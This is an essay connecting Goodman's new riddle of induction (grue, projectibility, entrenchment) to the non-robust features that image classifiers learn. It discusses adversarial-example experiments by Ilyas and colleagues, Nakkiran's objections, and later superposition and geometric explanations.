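# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the features neural networks learn

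## Goodman's riddle and what a learned feature is

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the new riddle of induction in a 1946 article and gave it its standard form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He showed that the same evidence supports contradictory predictions, depending on the predicates (descriptive words such as "green") in the generalisation. Philosophers still disagree about what makes some predicates fit for generalising and others unfit.

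Goodman had to invent an awkward predicate to make his point. An artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples to sort pictures or other inputs, develops its own ways of grouping cases during training. Some of these groupings predict well even though people cannot see what the grouped cases have in common, so Goodman's question about words now applies to working software.

### Green and grue

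Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* has been green. We would naturally conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduces the word "grue", which is true of things examined before *t* if and only if they are green, and of other things if and only if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore grue as well as green, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have exactly the same instances in their favour.

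Now take an emerald that a miner first digs up after *t*. If all emeralds are green, it will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because that is what "grue" means for a stone nobody examined before *t*. At most one of these predictions is right, and the stones already in the drawer are equally good evidence for both. (Strictly, emeralds are green by definition, since the word means "green beryl". Philosophers mostly ignore this, and the example works as well with grass.)

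If all emeralds are grue, some emeralds are green and others are blue, each keeps its colour, and people happen to examine the green ones first. A green stone examined before *t* is still green, and still grue, long afterwards. Many retellings instead define grue as "green before *t* and blue afterwards". Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, points out that this is not the original definition and that some proposed solutions work only against the altered one. A critic could reject the altered hypothesis because nothing would cause a stone to turn blue at *t*, but that objection doesn't apply to Goodman's version, in which no stone has to change colour.

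In another of Goodman's examples, "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far have been green, so anyone willing to generalise about emeroses should expect roses examined after *t* to be green. *Projectibility*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, concludes that a person free to choose odd concepts could confirm virtually anything.

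Goodman called a predicate projectible when its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases. "Conducts electricity" is projectible for copper because one conducting piece is some reason to expect the next piece to conduct. "Is a third son" is not projectible for the men in a particular room, even if every man asked so far has been one. Calling green projectible and grue unprojectible labels the difference between them but doesn't explain where it comes from.

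### Why grue is hard to dismiss

Many people's first reaction is that grue is a fake, bolted together from two honest colours. To answer this, Goodman used a companion word, "bleen", with the colours reversed. The four words then stand in these relations:

- **grue**: examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue
- **bleen**: examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green
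- **green**: examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen
- **blue**: examined before *t* and bleen, or not examined before *t* and grue

The last two lines follow from the first two. A stone that nobody examined before *t* and that is bleen must be green, by the definition of bleen. So a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would see green as the compound predicate, and would be equally justified. Counting clauses does not settle which hypothesis is simpler. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) observes that such a speaker would express our hypothesis that all emeralds are green as the claim that emeralds are grue up to a certain date and bleen from then on, which is more complicated than "All emeralds are grue".

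A second dismissal, that grue mentions a time and a law of nature should not, fails for two reasons. Under the same definitions, green also mentions a time if we start from grue and bleen. And a ban on properties tied to a particular moment would rule out good hypotheses in cosmology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

A better reply, from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, is that a person can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue without knowing whether *t* has passed. This asymmetry is real, but it depends on human eyes. An engineer could use a camera and a clock to build a lamp that lit up only for grue things, and someone who had to judge newly found stones by the lamp alone would need to know the date to work out which were green. Another reply is that green is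 connected to much else in physics, including wavelengths of light and traces of chromium in the stone, so someone who consistently used grue instead would have to rewrite optics and chemistry as well. Whether having to rewrite them counts as evidence against grue is a further question, and several of the standard answers to the riddle are attempts to show that it does.

### The riddle and Hume's problem

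David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had already asked what entitles anyone to expect observed patterns to continue. Roberts (2014), in *Again with the Grue!*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot show that a pattern will continue, because the pattern could fail without contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because the past success of expecting patterns to continue is itself a past pattern, and relying on it assumes what was to be shown.

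Solving Hume's problem would not solve Goodman's. Even if people may project past patterns into the future, their observations contain indefinitely many patterns, and, as Roberts says, it is logically impossible for all of them to continue. If emeralds stay green, for example, they stop being grue. Hume traced induction to habit. People who see one thing follow another often enough come to expect it. But his account doesn't explain why people form habits about greenness and none about grueness, though they have met both equally often.

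Writers differ on what kind of answer Goodman's question needs. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) reads Goodman as accepting that beliefs about the future cannot be justified, and as asking only why some statements count as legitimate conjectures while others with equal support do not. Roberts asks for something stronger, an epistemically justified way of choosing which patterns to expect to continue. The stronger demand is the one that matters for a machine, because a description of which conjectures people find acceptable would not by itself tell an engineer whether to trust a grouping that no person would have thought of. Roberts also doubts that the predicate is at fault, and tries to block the inference to blue emeralds by other means. Most writers have followed Goodman in looking for a property that separates good predicates from bad ones. Goodman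 proposed entrenchment, a predicate's record of use in past generalisations.

Grue can look like a party trick, but it is a case of something ordinary. Suppose a scientist has measured *n* points, at positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and all of them lie on a smooth curve $g(x)$. Then every curve of the form

$$h(x) = g(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

passes through the same points, because the added product is zero at each of them. By choosing the number *c*, one can make $h$ take any value at all at the next position. More measurements make the product longer and do not remove the freedom.

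### How a classifier learns its features

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bird" or "no bird", to an input. To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a further simple operation and passes on the output. The last layer produces a score for each label.

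The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Training improves them using photographs that people have already labelled. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The training program makes these changes, takes another batch of photographs and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the oddities of such systems, describes the result as an approximation to the function that links inputs with expected outputs. Nobody specifies which aspects of a photograph the network should use.

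What it ends up using are features. A feature is a function from an input to a number that a classifier can use. Average brightness is a feature, and so is a number that rises when a curved dark edge appears near the middle of the picture. In a simple case, the last layer computes

$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_k f_k(x)$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature that the earlier layers compute from the picture *x*, and each $w_i$ is the weight the network gives it. A positive score might mean "bird". Put a cut-off on a feature, so that values above it count as yes and values below as no, and the result is a predicate in Goodman's sense.

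*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction in which methods differ in the language of their hypotheses. Some produce rules or logical formulae, while deep neural networks produce chains of numerical transformations. In the emerald case, the conclusion depended entirely on the choice of language. Older image-recognition programs used features that engineers had designed, such as SIFT, a method for describing distinctive local patches of an image, so human judgement shaped the features before any learning began. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recounts how networks given little more than convolution (which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image) and a few related assumptions later outperformed those programs by a wide margin.

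A network can do well on its training photographs by memorising their accidental details, so engineers also test it on held-out photographs, which come from the same source but play no part in adjusting the weights. A network that has only memorised will do badly on these, so one that does well has learned something that holds beyond its training examples, at least within that source.

No amount of training data logically determines the labels of new cases. Suppose a network must judge whether each of 10 new photographs contains a bird. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, and every one is consistent with the training set. Whatever the network predicts, it gets 5 out of 10 right on average across those 1,024 possibilities. To do better in the actual world, a learner must favour some possibilities over others, and its preferences must suit that world. Inductive bias is whatever makes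 a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. It comes from the network's architecture, the training procedure and the way people prepare the data. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, researchers commonly defend an inductive bias by pointing to earlier problems on which it succeeded. As a defence of induction in general, this is the circular argument that Hume identified.

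### Three features in a thousand photographs

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs, half with a bird and half without, all from before 2027. Each photograph's date is part of the input. Three features match the label in every photograph.

The *shape* feature is positive when the outline of a bird is present and negative otherwise. The *pixel* feature responds to a faint, regular variation in brightness, far too weak for a person to notice, that happens to appear in all the bird pictures and none of the others. The *date-switched* feature equals the shape feature for photographs from before 2027 and has the opposite sign for later ones.

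A classifier built on any one of them makes no mistakes on the training set. If the engineers held back another 200 photographs from the same collection, and the same regularities run through those, it makes no mistakes there either. The features part company elsewhere:

| New photograph | Shape | Pixel | Date-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, 2026, ordinary file | bird | bird | bird |
| Bird, 2026, faint pattern removed | bird | no bird | bird |
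| Empty branch, 2026, faint pattern added | no bird | bird | no bird |
| Bird, 2028, faint pattern present | bird | bird | no bird |
| Empty branch, 2028, no pattern | no bird | no bird | bird |

Nothing in the 1,000 photographs favours one column over another. A network trained in the usual way would still probably not learn the date-switched feature, because the weights needed for the switch would not reduce the loss on any training picture. This preference comes from the network's inductive bias rather than from evidence in the photographs. Waiting until 2027 would expose this switch, but not one set for 2035.

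The pixel feature is the hard case because it fails when somebody alters the file, yet might predict correctly for every unaltered photograph ever taken. An engineer can demonstrate the failure today, without waiting for any date. The faint pattern might come from the texture of feathers, in which case it has a good deal to do with birds. Or it might come from a lens that birdwatchers favour, and disappear when they switch to another. The training data and the held-out data look the same either way.

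### From emeralds to adversarial examples

Real networks use patterns of roughly this kind. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers changed it too slightly for people to notice. Most researchers at first blamed these errors on accidents of the training set. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, published in 2019, suggested instead that the alterations act on features that help predict the label in unaltered pictures.

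*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) briefly used Goodman's riddle to discuss programs that learn to screen job applicants from twenty years of biased hiring. The philosopher Cameron Buckner was the first to connect the riddle with adversarial examples at length, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). (He defines grue things as green before a certain time and blue after it, but his argument doesn't depend on this version of the definition.) Buckner asked whether the patterns that networks pick up are real aspects of the world that people are badly equipped to perceive. He also suggested that some might be artefacts, produced by the interaction between the data and the method of processing.

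This leaves open whether anyone can say what makes a feature a legitimate basis for induction without appealing to what stands out to human perception or thought. People find both grue and a faint ripple in the pixels absurd on sight, so they cannot tell a bad predicate from an unfamiliar one by that reaction alone. It is also unclear whether the features behind adversarial examples are projectible, as green is, or gerrymandered, meaning that the cases they group share nothing that would make the grouping hold for new cases. Their success on held-out photographs is some evidence that they are projectible, but the date-switched feature would have succeeded equally well before 2027.

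## Non-robust features: the definition and the experiments

The pixel feature in the bird photographs was hypothetical. The evidence that real networks use similar features comes from adversarial examples and depends on how people make them.

The method resembles training, except that the program adjusts the picture instead of the weights. It works out how each colour value should move to raise the score of a wrong label, moves them all slightly that way, and repeats. After each step, it brings the picture back within a fixed limit on how far it may differ from the original. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. Some limits cap the change to any single colour value, often at 8/255 of its range. Others cap the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes,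 with each photograph represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changes of length 0.5 are enough to take a standard network from 95% correct to 0%. Spread evenly, a change of that length would move each number by less than 1% of its range.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately. This is odd if the errors are accidents of one network's training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations act on useful features, and that separate networks share a weakness because they learn similar features from similar data.

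### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Their definitions are for two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The team scales each feature *f* so that its average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (the source of the pictures) is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so a high average means that the feature is a good guide. Now let Δ be the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

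$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma ,$$

where "inf" means that the attacker picks the most harmful allowed change for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every γ of zero or more. Under attack it points, on average, to the wrong label. Researchers usually choose Δ to contain changes that people would not notice, and that is the only place where human perception enters the definition.

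A toy case shows how a feature can be both helpful and fragile. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each with variance 1 and mean 0.02*y*. If the noise is bell-shaped, the sign of any one number matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. Adding all 3,072 numbers and dividing by √3072, about 55.4, gives a feature that also has variance 1. But its mean is 0.02*y* × 55.4, or about 1.11*y*, so its sign matches the label about 87% of the time.

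If an attacker then shifts every number by 0.03 against the label (3% of its standard deviation), each number's mean in the label's direction falls from 0.02 to −0.01. The mean of the normalised sum falls from 1.11 to −0.55, and accuracy drops to about 29%, well below chance. Rescaled as the definition requires, the sum has a usefulness of 0.74 and a robust usefulness of −0.37.

A feature that consists of one number with variance 1 and mean 1.11*y* is also right 87% of the time, but the same shift of 0.03 lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two features are equally accurate on unaltered pictures, and ordinary training rewards only that accuracy. Adversarial training, the usual defence, attacks each training picture and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked version. It would therefore push a network away from the sum and towards the single number.

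A feature can be projectible even if it is easy to reverse. The sum isn't gerrymandered, because all 3,072 numbers correlate with the label, and these correlations will hold in new pictures from the same source.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed pictures sampled from two bell-shaped clouds with opposite centres and the same spread. The best classifier for these pictures measures differences relative to the spread in each direction, so a tiny change has a large effect in a direction where the pictures hardly vary. The limit on the attacker's changes uses ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a slightly simplified attacker, that the damage comes from this mismatch and is smallest when the clouds are equally wide in every direction. Adversarial training makes the network behave as though the narrow directions were wider, and therefore less informative,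 than they are.

### The robust dataset

If networks are fragile because their data contain useful non-robust features, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

For each training photograph, the program started from a different photograph chosen at random and altered it until the features that fed the filter network's last layer nearly matched those of the original. It then gave the altered picture the original's label. Because the starting photograph was random, anything left over from it was unrelated to the label. A control dataset was made in the same way from the features of an ordinary network. Its pictures mostly still look like the random starting photographs, so their labels seem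 wrong to a person.

They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the usual CIFAR-10 test photographs:

| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
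| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a network that withstood about half of the weaker attacks, so the training procedure can't be the only cause of the fragility. But adversarial training did far better, and the gap widens under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while their network trained on the robust dataset kept 2.0%. They found that most of the successful attacks on the second network still worked by changing features that other networks shared, and concluded that non-robust features had come back. The filter doesn't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features, because a robust feature can have brittle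 but useful parts that a network can learn through ordinary training.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment in the 2019 paper does the reverse and tries to leave a network only non-robust features to learn from. A photograph of a dog, for example, is altered slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, and is then labeled "cat", though it still looks like a dog. Once the whole training set has been treated this way, a new network is trained on it from random weights and tested on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

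There were two versions. In the random-label version, the program picked each target label by chance. In the fixed-label version, every class moved to the next one on the list, so that all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups of animals:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
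|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned some faint pattern that accompanied the label "cat" in altered pictures of other things, and that pattern also appears in real photographs of cats.

Accuracy was higher with random labels, but the result is weaker evidence because some of the visible features can leak through. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019), the same team's replies to its critics, explains this with a feature equal to 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, which an attacker can move by at most 0.1. Under random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, pushed up to 1.1, and half are dogs, pushed up to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the pictures labelled "dog"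 average −0.1 for the same reason. The visible difference between cats and dogs therefore still correlates weakly with the assigned labels, in the correct direction, and a network could learn from that. The researcher Gabriel Goh tested this and found that such leakage does give a small amount of test accuracy.

Fixed labels rule out this possibility. Every cat is labeled "dog" and has a visible-feature value of 0.9, while every dog is labeled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. The visible feature now predicts the wrong label almost perfectly. A network that relied on it would misclassify every ordinary cat and dog, so any success on ordinary photographs comes despite the visible feature.

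Ilyas and colleagues also compared the fixed-label network's answers with the shifted labels, which a network relying on visible features would give. On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, its answers matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. As a control, they altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network, whose features are mostly robust. The answers of a network trained on those pictures matched the true labels on only 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted labels on 65.5%, so slightly altering pictures and shifting their labels isn't enough to produce the effect. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately built test set, the fixed-label network scored 44% and the random-label network 55%, so the patterns are unlikely to be quirks of one much-used set of test photographs.

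The experiment also supports their account of transfer. They trained five network designs on a fixed-label set made with one network. The designs that did best on ordinary photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made against that network.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted these results and showed that other adversarial examples behave quite differently. His program altered each picture so that one network would give a chosen wrong label while ten other networks, trained from different random weights, kept giving the right one. The alterations fooled their target almost every time, yet hardly ever fooled a new network that had played no part in making them. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10, with these alterations and with ordinary ones:

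| Alterations | Fool a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit per colour value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per colour value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's alterations to the pictures exploit weaknesses specific to a single network. A network trained on these pictures learns to match the visible features to the shifted labels, as a person would, and learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary photographs.

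He also built a dataset that contained no fragile regularity. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds so well that an attacker would have to change every pixel by about 0.9 to fool it. But when he trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The fragility came from memorising the mislabelled examples, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

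Engstrom and colleagues conceded all this. They replied that they had meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing the bugs in networks will not get rid of the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything useful, which fits their claim that alterations that do one also do the other. That seems right, but one result in his table is awkward for them. With ordinary alterations and a limit per colour value, the trained network followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones (40.4% against 23.7%), the reverse of the 2019 result. How strongly a network favours non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack.

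Fooling a network does not prove that the network has found a regularity people cannot see. Showing this requires a further test, such as checking whether the same alteration affects other networks or whether a new network can learn from it.

### Grue by definition

Nakkiran's second objection is another form of Goodman's problem. He considers the 2019 definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution.

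The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers features built like grue. One is easy to construct for the bird photographs. It equals the shape feature on every picture that a camera could produce and has the opposite sign on every picture that somebody has altered. It is exactly as useful as shape, because usefulness is an average over unaltered pictures, and it is non-robust because one invisible alteration reverses its sign. "Altered" plays the role that "not examined before *t*" plays in the definition of grue.

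The fixed-label experiment is a harder test for the switched feature. The network trains only on altered pictures, where the new feature is shape with its sign reversed. Nothing in the training set shows that the sign should change back on ordinary photographs, and a network that learned reversed shape would get them wrong. The features that brought accuracy to 43.7% indicated the same classes in unaltered pictures as in altered ones. A switched feature would do this only if the network's inductive bias happened to supply the switch. This is better evidence of projectibility than a good score on held-out photographs, although all the pictures still come from one source.

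Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what non-robust features might look like. He studied features that are weighted sums of pixel values, $f(x) = a^{\top}x / \lVert a\rVert_{\Sigma}$, where *a* is the list of weights and the denominator does the rescaling. If the attacker's change has size at most ε, then

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_{\Sigma}} .$$

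The last term is the most an attacker can take away. The factor $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the furthest a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum. If each colour value has its own limit, it equals the sum of the absolute weights. In the toy case this gives 0.74 − 1.11 = −0.37, as before.

Goh then took the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs vary, and plotted how useful and how robust each one was. None was both useful and non-robust. Fine-grained patterns were non-robust, but each was nearly useless on its own. But he constructed useful, non-robust features by combining directions in two ways.

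An *ensemble*, such as the 3,072-number sum, adds up many weak, fragile features into a total that predicts well. A *containment* mixes one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless feature. For example, a feature could combine the shape of a bird with an irrelevant pattern that is very easy to disturb. It would predict birds because of the shape, but an attacker could reverse it by disturbing the pattern. The definition treats ensembles and containments alike. But a containment has no hidden regularity, since everything predictive about it is visible.

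Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition includes containments but argued that containments can't explain their experimental results. An attack on a containment would flip only the useless part, so in the fixed-label set the shape would be paired with the wrong label. A network trained on that set would then fail on ordinary photographs, but their networks succeeded. This argument is convincing, but it means that the experiment identifies something the definition doesn't capture. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

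### Explanations since 2025

Most of the field no longer treats the question as a choice between bugs and features. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists non-robust features as one of several explanations, alongside the geometry of the boundaries between classes, the nearly linear behaviour of networks, and the properties of their weight matrices.

The 2019 experiments have held up. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones, and the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8% when they used Nakkiran's kind of alteration. They also estimated how common bugs are by checking whether each successful attack on a network affected four others, identical except for their random starting weights. If the four reacted by less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures from the two classes, the example was probably a bug. At a limit of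 1/255 per colour value, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network fell below that line. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the strength that most researchers use. Bugs were also more fragile than ordinary adversarial examples. After small rotations, crops and colour changes of the sort used in training, about 86% of Nakkiran-style examples went back to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

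A weakness of this measure is that four networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, may share a tendency that comes from the design. Crawford and colleagues themselves write that features depend on how a network processes its input, and that the dataset doesn't determine them uniquely. It would take a separate test to show whether the same features appear under quite different learning methods.

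A newer group of explanations starts from how networks store features. Suppose a layer outputs 500 numbers. It could give each of 500 features its own direction, all at right angles, and read each one without disturbance from the others. To represent 5,000 features it has to use directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature *j* (with length 1) and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, the network reads

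$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. Few features are present in any ordinary picture, so the interference stays small. An attacker can add a trace of many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "bird" by 0.05, raising every one of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "bird" by 0.5, with no bird in the picture.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in miniature networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 numbers. More superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, by how well a second network reconstructed ResNet18's activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction was better for adversarially trained versions,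 which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last layer they examined, strongly attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, because these raise the loss under attack and interfere heavily with other features.

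Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted individual attacks from the overlaps. In small artificial networks, the best attacks they could find closely matched the predictions. When a network had enough room to keep every class at right angles to the others, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Their account also covers transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged the features differently when those features were unrelated in the training data, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced one arrangement.

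The fit is looser in image classifiers. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were compressed into two dimensions, overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well (a correlation of 0.89). For example, an attack that changed the classification of an image from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, though attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

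Superposition would change what a non-robust feature is. In the 2019 definition, fragility is a property of a function of the picture. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. The features that an attack activates might then have nothing in common except how the network stores them, which is close to what "gerrymandered" means. But the fixed-label result limits this argument. A new network learned from the alterations and then recognised untouched photographs, so the alterations must contain something that accompanies the class. Gorton and Lewis accept this when they suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test the suggestion.

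A geometric explanation has the same limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They did this many times and measured how many independent directions the results varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the results varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If "cat" takes up so much of the space of possible pictures, every photograph of a dog is close to something the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better. This explains how easy the attacks are, but not what a second network can learn from them, because being close to the "cat" region doesn't give an alteration any connection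 with actual cats.

Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs that adversarially trained networks classify better than standard networks do, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. The definition allows for this because usefulness is an average over all pictures, so a useful feature can still be wrong on some of them. The sum of 3,072 numbers, for example, is wrong on about 13% of unaltered pictures.

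## The view that a record of past use makes a feature projectible

Goodman answered his own riddle in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. People have made predictions with "green" for as long as they have had the word, and nobody made any with "grue" before he invented it. According to Goodman, this difference in history alone makes "green" projectible and "grue" unprojectible.

### Goodman's rules

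To project a hypothesis is to adopt it after checking only some of its cases. A hypothesis is *supported* if at least one checked case fits it, *violated* if at least one contradicts it, and *exhausted* if no cases remain to check. Only a supported, unviolated and unexhausted hypothesis is a candidate for projection. Before *t*, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are both candidates, so Goodman needed another way to choose between them.

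Goodman explained projectibility by entrenchment. A predicate becomes more entrenched whenever someone projects a hypothesis containing it or another predicate true of exactly the same things. The record therefore belongs to the class of things the predicate applies to, not to the word. French speakers who make predictions with "vert" add to the record of "green". If a chemist coined a new term for exactly the green things, it would immediately have the same record. So an unfamiliar predicate can be well entrenched, which matters for features that nobody has a word for.

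Goodman counted toward a predicate's record only the hypotheses that people had explicitly formulated and adopted. Without this restriction, someone could argue that grue has just as long a record as green, because everyone who predicted a green emerald before *t* could equally well have been predicting a grue one.

In the final version of his rule, from a 1970 paper with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, one hypothesis overrides another if they make incompatible claims about some case, the first is better entrenched, and the first doesn't conflict with a hypothesis that is even better entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden, and unprojectible if it is overridden itself. If two hypotheses conflict and neither overrides the other, people should project neither. The green and grue hypotheses conflict over stones first examined after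 *t*, and the green hypothesis overrides the grue one because "green" has the longer record of past use.

New predicates would be at a disadvantage if only their own past use counted, so Goodman let them inherit entrenchment from "parent" predicates. A parent applies to whole classes of things, one of which is the class that the new predicate picks out. "Army division", for example, is a parent of "soldier in the 26th division". People have long generalised about divisions, so a predicate for the soldiers of one newly formed division already has some entrenchment. Inherited entrenchment counts only when the competing predicates have about the same record of past use themselves.

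Parents also explain how a single observation can support a bold conclusion. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some bags are all black and others all white. She draws one black marble from another bag in the stack and concludes that the whole bag is black. One marble would normally be poor evidence for this, but the earlier bags give her good evidence that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called such a statement an overhypothesis. Its terms are parents of the terms in the narrower hypothesis. "Bag in the stack" is a parent of "marble in this bag", and "uniform in colour" is a parent of "black".

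### The rule applied to a non-robust feature

In the bird photographs, the pixel feature amounts to the hypothesis that every picture with the faint pattern shows a bird. The familiar rival hypothesis is that a picture without a bird's outline shows no bird. If nobody ever alters a file, and the pattern appears in exactly the pictures that contain the outline, these hypotheses never conflict, so nothing overrides the pixel hypothesis. The pattern is also as entrenched as the outline, because the two predicates are true of the same pictures.

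Now suppose an engineer adds the pattern to a picture of an empty branch. The pixel hypothesis implies that the picture shows a bird, the familiar one implies that it doesn't, and the familiar one is far better entrenched. Goodman's rule therefore rejects the pixel hypothesis, and rejects all of it, including its predictions about untouched photographs. (Strictly, the rule covers all actual cases, future ones included, so a single altered file at any date is enough.)

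Restricting the hypothesis to unaltered pictures removes the conflict, so the rule permits the projection. This restriction is less contrived than "examined before *t*", because people have long made predictions about altered and unaltered photographs, which gives "unaltered" its own record of past use. It is sensible to rely on the pixel feature only for pictures straight from a camera, but doing so requires knowing which files somebody has altered, and the alterations are invisible.

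The rule also fails to capture an important difference between the pixel feature and the switched feature, which reverses its sign on altered pictures. It rejects both in general and permits both for unaltered pictures. The fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues separated features of these two sorts, but records of past use don't distinguish them, because nobody had used either feature.

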